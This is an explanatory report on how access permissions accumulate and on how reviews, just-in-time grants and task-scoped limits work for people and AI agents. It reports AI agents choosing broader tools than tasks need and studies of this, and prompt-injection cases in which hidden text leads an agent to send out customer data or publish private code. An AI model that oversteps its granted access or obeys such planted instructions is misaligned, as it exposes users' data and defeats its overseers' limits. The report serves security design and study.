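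An AI system that explained its recommendations might have more influence than these simple defaults, which were the same on every line and gave students no reason to trust them. That would help when the advice is right but do more damage when it's wrong. The experts were particularly worried that reviewers would accept recommendations without thinking, because one faulty rule could then cause the same mistake across a company.

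Large language models might be able to translate obscure permission names into plain language, or compare a permission with a description of someone's job. Kern suggests using them to find errors in access data and give reviewers a better overview, but says he knew of no research that had tried this. A model would still need reliable information about current work, and couldn't detect that Maria's sick colleague had returned if nobody had recorded it.

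### Entitlements nobody lists and revocations nobody carries out

A careful reviewer can remove only what appears on the list, and removal then depends on someone carrying out the decision. For the organisation as a whole:

removal share = share of excess that is listed × share of listed excess that reviewers reject × share of rejections carried out

If a review lists 80% of a company's excess entitlements, reviewers reject 75% of those, and administrators carry out 90% of the rejections, the company removes 54% of the excess. If reviewers reject only 5%, it removes 3.6%. The telecoms company's 5% estimate covers only reviewers' decisions, so the share of excess removed from its systems may have been lower.

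Inventories can easily be incomplete. The telecoms campaign covered 13 applications, but a provider with more than 15,000 employees very probably had more. For comparison, the financial services company had 662. The campaign also covered only 10,891 employees, although some of the others may have had no access to those applications. A company may sensibly leave harmless systems out, but a finished campaign then provides no evidence about the permissions in them.

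KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, notes that organisations without sound procedures for managing users often rely on reviews as a catch-all. Gaps in the inventory matter more in these organisations, because nothing else is likely to remove access that a review misses.

Reviews can also miss unneeded permissions that are bundled into roles, which is a less visible gap. Many companies grant access through roles, so that everyone with the role "purchasing officer" receives the same permissions. This gives managers fewer lines to read. But a manager who confirms that Maria is a purchasing officer also approves every permission in the role, including any that purchasing officers stopped needing years ago. Groll and colleagues distinguish between reviewing who holds a role and reviewing the role itself. Only a review of the role itself would reveal that it contains too many permissions.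 Their own study dealt with assignments of permissions to accounts.

Software accounts are especially easy to omit. The telecoms company's list paired employees with permissions, which left no natural place for an application that no employee owns. Microsoft's old test application was this kind of account. If such an account never appears on a list, more careful managers and better recommendations won't remove its access. The organisation first has to find it and make somebody responsible for it.

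A permission can also remain after a reviewer correctly rejects it. An administrator may overlook the instruction, or remove the permission in the application without changing the rule that grants it. If Maria's right to place orders comes from her old role, the access system may restore it the next time it updates the application. Kern likewise notes that correcting an error found in a review means changing the underlying access policy. A company can check for this by exporting its permissions again and comparing them with the list of rejections. Groll and colleagues counted decisions but don't report how many the company carried out, so their study doesn't show how common this failure is.

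The remedy depends on which part of the process is weak. At the telecoms company, if the 5% estimate is roughly right, reviewers' decisions were probably a much bigger problem than failures to carry them out. A company with careful reviewers but hundreds of unlisted software accounts should focus on its inventory. Reporting only the percentage of completed decisions would not show which of these problems a company has.

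### Responsibility and evidence

Access reviews also serve purposes other than removing permissions. Baumer and colleagues list several, such as establishing who is responsible for a permission, finding access that people lack and correcting poor data. After a theft or a break-in, investigators can use the review record to find out who approved the access and when. Auditors need evidence that the organisation checks its permissions, and a dated decision by a named person is easy to inspect.

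This defence is convincing about responsibility, but review records can mislead. A record of 67,116 approvals doesn't prove that reviewers understood what they were approving. Baumer and colleagues argue that a wrong approval is worse than a wrong revocation, because it makes unneeded access look legitimate and creates a false sense of security. They also question whether it is fair to hold managers responsible for more decisions than they can reasonably judge. An organisation could reduce both problems by letting reviewers answer "I don't know" and sending those cases to someone better informed, provided the access doesn't stay in place while nobody answers.

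Records of wrong decisions can still be valuable. By comparing the telecoms reviewers' decisions, the algorithm found the two departed employees whose access a manager had rejected and an administrator had approved. The company's experts considered such findings especially useful because they revealed faults in the wider process. Removing the two leavers' remaining permissions fixed only their cases, but making sure administrators are told about every departure would prevent the same problem when others leave.

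## Does granting privileges only when needed prevent accumulation?

Just-in-time access ends each privilege at a set time, so unlike an access review, it doesn't depend on anyone recognising that a permission is no longer needed. Li reports in *Access Service* that after introducing such a system, the software company Segment had 90% fewer people with privileged access, meaning powerful rights such as changing a live system or other people's accounts. But people and agents keep the ability to ask for privileges, and that ability can accumulate in much the same way.

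### One request from start to finish

Suppose Maria, now a budget analyst, sometimes still covers for the colleague who approves payments. An administrator makes her eligible, which means she may request the right to approve payments but doesn't yet hold it. When an invoice comes due, she requests the right, gives a reason and says how long she needs it. The system checks the request against the firm's rules, then approves it automatically or sends it to a person to decide. Once the request is approved, the system adds the right to her account and starts a timer. She approves the invoice, and the system removes the right when the time runs out.

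Google Cloud describes a stricter version for its own staff. Software evaluates the employee's stated reason for access, such as a support ticket, along with their role and the circumstances. A second employee must approve the request if the software requires it, and the customer must also approve if they have signed up for that option.

*Killing Standing Privileges* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, recommends limits of 30 to 60 minutes for routine changes and a few hours for maintenance, with a documented justification for anything longer. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management product lets an administrator cap a single activation at anywhere from 1 to 24 hours.

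How well the checks work depends on their settings. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* explains that human approval is optional. An administrator can also make users enter a support ticket number, but the product doesn't check the number against any ticketing system. If an organisation names several approvers, the first to respond decides, and Microsoft's *Lab 26*, a training exercise, notes that an organisation can't require two approvals. Where approval isn't required, a request could therefore succeed with an invented ticket number.

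### Zero standing privilege

Zero standing privilege means that nobody holds privileged rights between tasks. Requiring approval is not enough to achieve it. At Segment, an engineering manager used to consider each request and look for a less powerful role that would do, but the access he granted lasted until the employee left the company. The table compares four ways a firm could let Maria approve payments.

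| Arrangement | What Maria holds between uses | What ends automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Standing privilege given with a job | the right to approve payments | nothing |
| One approval that never lapses | the right to approve payments | nothing |
| Permanent eligibility | the ability to request the right | each activation |
| Eligibility with an end date | the ability to request the right | each activation, and later the eligibility |

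The first two arrangements differ only on the day Maria receives the right. After that, under both, she can approve payments at any time without asking, and so can anyone who takes over her account.

*Role-Based Access Control*, guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, says Microsoft's product ensures that an administrator has privileges only when a task requires them. This is a slight overstatement, because the privileges last until a timer runs out, which can be after the task is finished. If Maria approves her invoice in the first ten minutes of an eight-hour activation, she may hold the right for another 7 hours and 50 minutes.

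### What changed at Segment

Li's account is undated, but ramimac.me's *Just-in-Time Cloud Access* (2023), a list of tools and company case studies, dates it to 2021. Before building the new system, Segment compared the privileged roles each employee held with those they had used in the previous 30 days, and found that 60% of this access was unused.

Under the new system, an engineer requests one role for a set time and chooses an approver from a list of people who work closely with the application. Nobody can approve their own request. A program removes expired access once a day, so a grant may last up to a day past its deadline. After the change, nobody had long-lived access to the privileged roles in Segment's Amazon and Google cloud accounts.

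Removing only the unused access would have produced a fall of about 60%. The reported fall of 90% suggests that the system also ended access people needed only occasionally, although the two figures measure slightly different things. Segment also found that more people had used administrator roles in the previous 30 days than still held them at the end, so some had evidently finished their work and lost the access on schedule.

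These figures come from the company that built the tool, and Li doesn't report how many people could still obtain each role or whether security incidents became rarer. The list on ramimac.me has more than 20 entries, including one from 2024 about OpenAI's internal tool, AccessManager. Companies with disappointing results are less likely to write about them. No published study appears to have measured whether break-ins or misuse declined after an organisation adopted just-in-time access, so the argument that it prevents harm relies on how the mechanism works and on surveys.

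There is good reason to expect some benefit from just-in-time privileges. A thief who steals a password gets less from an account with no active privileges and has to request them, which leaves a record. Mistakes should also do less damage when an administrator holds fewer permissions at the time. A Google book quoted by ramimac.me gives the example of an administrator who accidentally issues a command to delete all the data.

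### How eligibility accumulates

In Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Identity Management*, an organisation can make eligibility permanent or set it to expire. Permanent eligibility can build up just as Maria's permissions did, because nobody has a pressing reason to end it.

Suppose 200 engineers at a firm hold standing administrator rights over a database. The firm replaces these rights with permanent eligibility to activate them, and each engineer does so twice a month for eight hours each time. On average, four or five engineers then hold the rights at any moment, a fall of about 98%. But an intruder who takes over any of the 200 accounts can still request administrator rights. If someone carefully reviews each request, the intruder may well fail. If the system approves requests automatically, the intruder may be delayed by only a minute or two. A firm that reports the 98% fall should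 therefore also report how many accounts remain eligible.

Excess eligibility is at least easier to find than ordinary excess access. The system records every activation, so a reviewer who doesn't understand a role's name can still see that its holder last used it two years ago. A firm could remove any eligibility that has gone unused for, say, 90 days, except for emergency roles.

### Approval rules and long grants

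The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that a system might approve low-risk requests automatically and send riskier ones to a person, which leaves approvers more time for the decisions that need it. But an approval rule can become a lasting permission. If a rule approves every request from the address-correcting agent to change customer records, the agent effectively keeps that right until somebody deletes the rule, even if the job finished months ago.

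Having to request a privilege may discourage a person from using it casually. It is much less likely to restrain a software agent, which can easily file a request before every action and write a plausible reason for it. Sending all of the agent's requests to a person would help only if that person didn't start approving them out of habit.

Long grants also weaken just-in-time access. Segment offered periods of one day, one week, two weeks and four weeks. An engineer who needs a role for an hour each month but chooses four weeks every time holds it almost continuously. Avoiding another request gives people a reason to choose the longest period. Segment's approvers could refuse a request if the period seemed too long for the task.

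For everyday work, Segment also offered grants whose end date is extended each time the holder uses them. This is convenient for staff, though Segment did not offer it for more sensitive roles. Such grants would suit agents poorly, because an agent may use a permission that nobody needs it to use. A program that opens the customer database every night would keep renewing its own access even if everyone had stopped reading its output, so its renewal probability in the earlier model of expiry would be 1.

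### Emergency access

An engineer repairing a failed system at night may find no approver available. Organisations therefore keep emergency accounts or procedures that skip the normal checks. Segment's emergency access has its own approval requirements.

The best evidence of how such an exception can become routine comes from a doctoral thesis, *Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational* (Bartsch, 2012). A medium-sized company added an "exception mode" button to a web application its staff used for daily work. Pressing it let employees exceed their normal permissions and turned the top of the screen red. The system then prompted a supervisor to review what they had done. Bartsch expected employees to use the mode sparingly, and analysed the application's log for all of 2010.

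Nine of the 26 employees who could use exception mode did so. It accounted for 9.8% of all recorded actions by those 26 over the year and 19.2% in the second half, when almost all the use occurred. One secretary carried out nearly half of her 54,358 actions in this mode. She started by covering for colleagues on holiday at another branch, and continued after they returned because the branch was busy.

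One employee in Bartsch's study never got a suitable permanent role because exception mode already let her do the work. A branch manager told Bartsch that he had meant to learn from the exceptions but received so many that he stopped paying attention. Bartsch found no malicious use, but an exception for a temporary need had turned into regular access without anyone deciding that it should. The study covers one company and five interviews, so it can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

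Bartsch suggests giving each employee a budget of exceptions, which a supervisor must deliberately increase when it runs out. The supervisor would then revisit the decision periodically instead of missing it among hundreds of similar notices.

### The system that grants the privileges

A system that grants powerful permissions needs powerful permissions itself. Segment's cloud accounts had more than 150 combinations of account and role, and its tool needed lasting authority to add people to the privileged ones and remove them. An intruder who gained control of the tool might be able to grant any of those privileged roles to any account they chose. The people who maintain the approver lists also have more influence than their own permissions suggest, because they decide who can approve requests.

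Some administrators can bypass the time limits. According to Microsoft, a global administrator, who has the widest powers in its identity system, can assign other administrator roles permanently. An organisation can therefore remove standing privileges from most of its staff, but the granting system and the few people who run it must keep some. This is probably worthwhile, since a firm can watch a few powerful accounts more closely than hundreds, but it makes each of those accounts more valuable to an attacker.

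### The first credential an agent needs

An agent must prove its identity to the granting system before it can request a privilege. This requires a credential, but the system is meant to avoid issuing credentials in advance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this the bootstrap paradox. A developer in a hurry can get around it by giving the agent a permanent credential for everything it might need, but this brings back standing privilege.

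The paper proposes separating identity from authority. The first credential would only identify the running program, without giving it any right to act. The cloud platform that starts the address-correcting agent could confirm the agent's identity. The agent would then request permission to change a particular customer's address and specify whose instruction it was following. The granting system would check the person, the firm's policy and the requested change before issuing a short-lived right to make that change.

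Separating identity from authority is a clear improvement on a permanent master key, because a thief who copies the identity credential can't use it directly to change a record. But the thief can still use it to request privileges, and will get whatever the granting system would approve for that agent. If automatic rules approve everything the agent asks for, the separation adds little protection beyond a record of each request.

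Surapani and colleagues also point out that no widely adopted format describes the task a person has approved in a way that a database or mail server can enforce, and better credentials wouldn't fix this. The server can confirm that the agent may change addresses, but not that a particular change is part of the approved task. Their paper reviews 89 sources and proposes a design, but it doesn't measure how well the separation works in a running company.

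An agent's access can also grow without any new request for privileges. In the paper's example, an organisation approves an agent to read a calendar and later connects it to tools for email, files or payments. A check that runs only when developers release new code would miss this change, because the agent's own code stays the same. The paper recommends requiring a new approval whenever someone adds a tool, changes how one works or lets the agent delegate to another agent. Without these approvals, the agent becomes eligible for more access as its list of tools grows.

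### How many organisations have adopted it

The main adoption figures come from two companies that sell these controls, so both have an interest in finding that most organisations lack them. CyberArk (2026) commissioned the polling firm Censuswide to survey 500 US workers in technical roles in November 2025. About five of them (1%) said their organisation had fully implemented a modern just-in-time model, but many of the others may work for organisations that use it for some systems. 91% said that at least half of their privileged access was always on, though 76% said their privileged access strategy was ready for AI, cloud and mixed environments.

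Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026) used the same polling firm to survey 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries, all of whom were using or testing AI. The survey included questions specifically about standing access for non-human identities and AI agents.

| Statement about standing access for software and agents | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| It is necessary to meet uptime expectations | 74% |
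| It increases risk | 73% |
| Security teams often accept it under operational pressure | 68% |
| The organisation lacks viable alternatives | 59% |

If the same people answered the first two questions, at least 47% believe both that standing access is risky and that they need it. They have some reason to think they need it, because without standing access, an agent that works overnight will stop if the granting system fails or its approver is asleep. But a firm can schedule temporary access in advance, so that the agent receives its rights at two in the morning and loses them at three. The system would still have to be working, but nobody would have to be awake.

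Another answer in the survey also makes the 59% figure look less decisive. When Delinea asked for the single biggest barrier to reducing standing access, only 15% chose a lack of alternatives, while 25% chose concerns about performance or reliability and 18% chose the business's demand for speed. Many of those who say they have no alternative may mean that the available ones seem too slow or unreliable.

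When asked how software and agents most commonly receive access, 35% of respondents named long-lived credentials and 17% named just-in-time authorisation. These answers are volunteers' opinions, and neither company checked them against records of who held which permissions. They make it likely that standing privilege is still common, but are weak evidence for any exact percentage.

### Workarounds

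Just-in-time access requires people to make more requests, and if requests are tiresome, people may get access in other ways. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *How Users Bypass Access Control*, studied the experiences of 118 employees at a multinational company. They traced most of the problems to slow procedures for changing permissions and to inexperienced people deciding on them, and found that employees responded by bypassing the controls.

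In his thesis, Bartsch counts 58 mentions of workarounds in the interviews, although employees said they generally tried to follow the rules. Password sharing came up 21 times. Employees also described sending documents by email or on disc instead of having the permissions changed (12 mentions) and copying them to places that others could open (3). One employee described teams that set up spare accounts in advance for temporary staff. People with complaints may have been more likely to take part, and these are counts of mentions, so they don't show how common each practice was.

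Workarounds for a refused or delayed permission can create more excess access than the permission itself would have. If Maria can't get the right to approve payments in time and borrows her colleague's password, she can do everything that colleague can do until the password changes. The system that grants privileges can't withdraw this access because it didn't grant it, and it can't withdraw a document copied to her inbox for the same reason. A firm's count of standing privileges could therefore fall while some of the access moves into shared accounts and private copies.

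No study has measured whether employees work around access controls after a firm adopts just-in-time access. The employees Bartsch and Sasse studied were mostly struggling with slow requests for lasting permissions, and one said a request could take months. Segment reported much faster responses once it spread approvals among many people, which should make borrowing a password less tempting. In CyberArk's survey, 63% of respondents said employees bypass controls to move faster. Hardly any of their organisations had fully adopted just-in-time access, so most of that bypassing must have happened at organisations that hadn't.

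Bartsch's comparison of two file-sharing systems at the multinational suggests that speed and care can conflict. For shared folders, employees filled in forms that went to their manager and then to the person responsible for the folder. For SharePoint sites, they clicked a link that emailed whoever ran the site. Employees mentioned 59 problems with procedures for the folders and 29 for SharePoint, and fewer workarounds for SharePoint. But they mentioned 23 problems with the decisions themselves for SharePoint and 9 for the folders, partly because the people running the sites often had no training in security. Segment's approvers knew their systems well, which may be how it gained speed without the same loss of judgement, though Segment didn't report checking whether their decisions were right.

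Employees can also use agents to get around a slow process. In Delinea's report, the security trainer Gerald Auger describes an accountant who installs an agent and runs it under his own account. A security team watching the network can't tell which of them is acting, and the agent has all the accountant's access without having requested any. Surapani and colleagues warn that burdensome rules encourage people to run unregistered agents like this one. They recommend making it easier to register an agent and get narrow, temporary credentials than to get a shared password.

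## Can permissions be limited to what each task needs?

Permissions can be limited to each task to a useful extent, but current methods still grant some access that tasks don't need and withhold some that they do. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested software that reads an agent's task and chooses its permissions. The software removed about 84% of the risk-weighted access an agent would have had with every permission switched on. In more than a fifth of the tasks, it also withheld access the agent needed.

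### Duration and width

A short time limit doesn't make up for a broad scope. Suppose an agent's token lasts ten minutes and covers everything its owner can do. If the agent can read 100 customer records a second, it can copy 60,000 before the token expires, or 30,000 if the token lasts half as long. If the token covers only one customer's record, the agent can copy only that record, even if the token lasts all day.

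Permissions can be narrowed in several ways. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that ties each of an agent's tools to an action, a resource and a list of permitted purposes. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) adds limits on the values the agent may use, such as the amount and destination account of a bank transfer. An agent that may only pay €240 to a supplier's usual account has much less opportunity for misuse than one that can pay anybody.

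### A billing bug

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a bug that charges Irish customers sales tax twice. The firm could give the agent access to everything its engineers use, or only to what this repair seems to need.

| | Role-wide permissions | Task-wide permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Code | read and change all the firm's code | read the billing code; change a separate working copy |
| Customer data | read the customer and billing databases | read ten affected invoices, without names |
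| Live systems | release code; change settings | none |
| Communication | send mail; contact any website | reply to the bug report |

A customer's complaint attached to the bug report might contain hidden instructions to send the customer list to an outside address. An agent with role-wide permissions could open the list and send it, but task-wide permissions would prevent both.

Narrow permissions don't prevent misuse of the access a task requires. The hidden text could still cause the agent to damage the billing code, so an engineer should check the repair before releasing it.

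### Choosing permissions from the task description

Somebody has to work out which permissions each task needs, as in the right-hand column of the table. Firms settled for role-wide permissions partly because doing this for every task of every employee would take too long. Noyan argues that agents are different because their tasks arrive as text that software can read.

In Noyan's system, each department has a fixed list of the permissions its agents may ever hold. A small language model trained for the purpose reads the task and scores each permission from 0 to 1. The system selects those that score above a threshold, which is higher for riskier permissions. Rules taken from company policy then break up dangerous combinations. For example, one rule stops agents outside the data team from both reading the database and making web requests.

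permissions granted = (role's permissions ∩ permissions predicted from the task) − one from each forbidden pair

The test used 600 task descriptions written by a language model for six departments of an invented company. Each had a label listing the minimum permissions the task needed, out of 15 possible ones, and an independent expert's labels matched these almost perfectly. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks, then tested it and two alternatives on the other 100.

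| Classifier | Tasks with an excess permission | Tasks missing a needed one |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model based on word counts | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, shown six examples | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on the 500 tasks | 23% | 21% |

RoBERTa-large is very small by current standards and took about 14 minutes to train. At the lowest thresholds Noyan tried for the model, the share of tasks missing a needed permission fell to 16%, but the share with excess permissions rose to 41%.

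The department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. Both figures are relative to an agent that holds all 15 permissions, which exaggerates the benefit, because few firms would give a legal assistant an engineer's tools. The classifier removed 78.3% of the access that the ceilings had left. The published averages also imply that the tasks needed about nine-tenths of the access that remained after both steps.

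The policy rules had no measurable additional effect when applied after the classifier. Noyan then removed the classifier to test the rules as a fallback. They cut the access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. A role often includes both permissions in a forbidden pair even when the task needs only one, and the rules removed one regardless. Blocking an agent only when it tried to use the second permission would have spared 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, though Noyan hasn't tested a system that does this.

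Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a version would be fit for real use only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a needed permission and precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, averaged at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. The recommended version had a precision of 0.915 but left 21% of tasks without a permission they needed. In those tasks, an agent would fail or have to stop and ask for more permissions.

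The system could do worse in practice than in the tests. Every test task was legitimate, and Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who alters the task description could make the classifier grant too much access. The classifier was also trained and tested on the same six departments, and the design doesn't prevent scope from expanding over several steps.

The list of permissions also limits how closely access can match a task. A single permission covers reading the whole database, so for the billing bug, even a perfect classifier could only grant access to every invoice or to none. Noyan found that this permission accounted for a quarter of the excess grants, and recommends splitting it before improving the classifier further.

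### Agents that choose broader tools than they need

A permission system limits what an agent can do, but the agent may still have several ways to do a task within those limits. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) found that 6 of 11 language models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, as cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026).

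Yang and colleagues wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones. To check the time of a meeting, for example, an agent might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that can also open email and files. Two language models and human reviewers checked that every tool could do the job alone, so no agent needed a broad one. The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if, within five turns, the agent used a broad tool before it had tried all three narrow ones.

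Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10%. The errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in 35 more after trying two. This resembles the administrator who opens a whole folder because a narrower fix takes longer, but here the agent makes the choice.

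Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It lowered one model's rate from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training models specifically to choose narrow tools worked better and cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. These results come from a simulation where a narrow tool was always sufficient. In real work, an agent often can't be sure that a narrow tool will be enough, and switching to a broader one after repeated failures may be reasonable.

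### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose letting an agent's permissions expand during a task and then shrink back. The agent starts with a small baseline and can request more within limits set by its owner. Each extra permission has a time limit and uses up part of a budget that slowly refills. A ceiling also forbids certain combinations, however much budget is left. For example, a single session can't involve untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things.

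The price depends on how powerful the permissions are, how close the session is to a forbidden combination and how often the agent has asked:

cost per minute = closeness × sum of (power × repeat-request factor)

In the paper's example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The closeness multiplier is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already contains. For a combination of three parts, the multiplier is 1.5 when the session contains one part and 3 when it contains two, and the system refuses the third.

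The agent in the example fixes a failing program after reading public bug reports, which count as untrusted text. Permission to read the code adds 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to change it as well opens a public channel, so the rate rises to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or about 14 with the increase for a second request. The agent reads for six minutes, writes for six and gives both permissions back, for a total of 93 units. Requesting both for 20 minutes at the start would have brought the total to 240.

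In a second example, the agent reads hidden instructions to collect its user's private code and publish it. It gains access to eight private projects before the budget runs out, and keeps access to each for 11 to 18 minutes. The ceiling blocks publication throughout. The block continues after the agent loses access to the projects, because the system records what the session has read.

The proposal guarantees a limit on extra access, measured as each permission's power multiplied by the minutes it is held. Over any period, the total can't exceed the sum of the starting budget, the refill and anything the owner adds. In the example, the budget starts at 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so the limit for the first hour is 900, enough to hold 15 extra read permissions for the whole hour. As Parkinson and colleagues note, this limits exposure but not harm, since a disclosure can happen in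 seconds. The guarantee fails if the agent can reach a password or tool that the system doesn't control.

The paper's only test is a short simulation with scripted behaviour and numbers chosen to illustrate the idea. It shows that the rules are consistent with each other, but gives no evidence that a real agent would use permissions sparingly.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested that part of the idea in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran eight models on the same 544 scenarios and added a label to each tool stating its power and a cost from 1 to 10. The models could ignore the labels. In one scenario, the agent had to record an employee's new manager. The ordinary personnel tool had a cost of 3, and editing the database directly had a cost of 8. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most.

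| Information added | Used a broad tool before trying every narrow one | Finished without a broad tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Cost labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to prefer the least privilege | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

The labels halved early use of broad tools, but mostly because the model tried each narrow tool once before switching to a broad one, even though a second attempt at any narrow tool would have worked. The original measure therefore misses much of the unnecessary use of broad tools. Without labels, Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on that measure but used a broad tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

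Combining the labels with the instruction worked better, but five of the eight models still finished fewer than a third of the scenarios without a broad tool, whatever information they had. That partly reflects caution, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 often stopped and reported the errors, which counted as not finishing. The researchers didn't test newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which drafted the labels, or combine the labels with an enforced budget. Their results support labels as an easy addition to enforced limits, but give no reason to rely on an agent's restraint alone.

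### Needs that nobody can list in advance

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic difficulty in limiting an agent's permissions to what each task needs. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and others can check the list against its code. An agent has no fixed program and may have no developer who knows the task, so its permissions have to come from a user's short request, which often leaves out a lot.

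In one example, a user asks an agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site where programmers manage code. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, and the agent finds that it depends on another one. Reading the second issue would improve the summary, but the agent learned about it from text that an outsider may have written. The system has to decide whether reading it is a sensible extension of the task or the start of an attack.

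The same thing could happen with the billing bug. The fault may turn out to be in tax code that several products share and the task-wide permissions don't cover. The request is also unclear about whether "fix" includes refunding customers who paid twice. The evaluation of *AgentCap* avoids this difficulty because its developers had the descriptions of the test tasks when they wrote the permission rules.

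Even a complete description of a task may not determine which permissions it needs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found that between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks using Microsoft Graph, which gives software access to Microsoft's office services, had more than one smallest sufficient set of permissions. The figure for Google's services was 3.2%. The alternative sets always allowed different operations, so someone has to decide which operations the firm would rather expose.

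The usual reply is that permissions can start narrow and widen on request. *Beyond OAuth* describes a system that uses the task to decide which actions to allow and asks the user about anything else. If the billing agent needs the shared tax code, the engineer approves access to that code only. This answers the objection for starting permissions, because a wrong prediction interrupts the task instead of making it fail, but safety then depends on whoever answers the requests.

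*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted about 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic then introduced an automated check, which missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. An attacker can also influence the reason an agent gives for a request. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that the explanation shown to the owner come from the system's own records of the task and the permissions requested.

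### Widening as a ratchet

Permissions can accumulate within a single task when an agent can request more as it works. The billing agent gets access to the shared tax code, then to the test database, then to a second product that uses the same code. Each request follows from the last, and the agent has no reason to give anything back. If it makes ten requests and people approve 93% of them, it ends with about nine extra permissions, some of which it may have needed only for a minute.

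If an agent returns to its baseline permissions when a task ends, it can accumulate only what it acquires during that task. An assistant that works for months in one continuous session never reaches that point, so each permission needs its own time limit. Elastic least privilege also lets the agent return permissions early, which stops the charge against its budget, and withdraws all extra permissions when the budget runs out. Zhang and colleagues propose removing each extra permission as soon as the action that required it is complete.

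None of these resets clears what an agent has read from its working memory. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that erasing this memory between tasks is secure but makes the agent less useful. In the GitLab example, the agent would have to read the issue again before summarising it. Keeping the memory while reducing the permissions is more convenient, but any hidden instructions also stay in the memory.

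Permissions can also accumulate more slowly, across tasks. If an agent keeps requesting the same permission, elastic least privilege recommends that the agent's owner add it to the baseline. The system also recommends removing baseline permissions the agent doesn't use, and the owner must approve both kinds of change. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable additions could still leave the agent with more permissions than it needs.

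Removing unused permissions would help less with agents that choose broader tools than they need. Such an agent may use a broad permission every day when a narrower one would do, and its records would make the broad permission look essential. A firm could test whether the agent needs it by withdrawing it for a few tasks and seeing whether the agent still finishes them.

### Permissions inherited from a user

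An agent can act with its user's permissions or have its own identity. The first option is easier to set up, but the agent then inherits every permission the user has accumulated. If Maria, the budget analyst, asks such an agent to summarise the ledger, it can also add a supplier, enter an invoice and approve the payment. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. An agent that inherits a user's permissions may therefore get a lot of access that the user never uses.

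Their example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, another site for storing code. With an older type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, on every project its user can reach. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one project. The stolen-code example above is based on a reported attack in which text in a public project led an agent to publish private ones. A token limited to reading the one project would have prevented the attack, but it would also have stopped the assistant from fixing the code in its next task.

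A separate identity lets a firm give the agent its own limits and tell its actions apart from the user's. It can also create the opposite problem. If an agent that serves a whole department can read every salary, a junior clerk might obtain a colleague's pay by asking for it. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. To avoid both problems, a system can allow only what passes every test:

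allowed = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs

Maria's agent could then read the ledger and nothing else, whatever old rights she still holds.

### Passing work to another agent

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. The billing agent might ask a second agent to run the tests, and that agent needs to read the changed code but not the invoices. If each agent can pass on only permissions it already holds, no agent further down the chain can have more than the first. But an agent could still pass on all its permissions, including ones the next agent doesn't need.

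To narrow permissions at each step, the system has to predict what the next agent needs, and the errors add up. If each of three hand-offs independently had a 21% chance of leaving out a necessary permission, about half of all chains would be missing one. Smaller subtasks may be easier to predict, so this could be too pessimistic, but the risk gives developers a reason to pass on more than necessary. Some developers already request too much access through OAuth, a common method for letting one service act for a user on another. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025), which concerns a standard for communication between agents, cites a finding that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web requested permissions they didn't need.

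In Zhang and colleagues' design, a filter decides what personal information the receiving agent gets, and the system can ask the user for a reason if a release seems unjustified. The decision therefore doesn't depend on the agent handing over the work, which may have read malicious text.

Narrow permissions held by different agents can still be dangerous in combination. If one agent can read invoices and another can contact any website, the first can send the second what it has read. Elastic least privilege makes an agent and its helpers share one budget and one record of what they have accessed, so the limits apply to the whole group. The record can't track information passed to an unrelated agent, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open how to apply the limits when the agents belong to different owners.

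## What do expiring credentials stop, and what do they leave in place?

A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. It reduces the rightful holder's access only if the renewal process checks whether the holder still needs that access. Many systems renew credentials without checking this, so a program can keep the same access for years using credentials that each last an hour.

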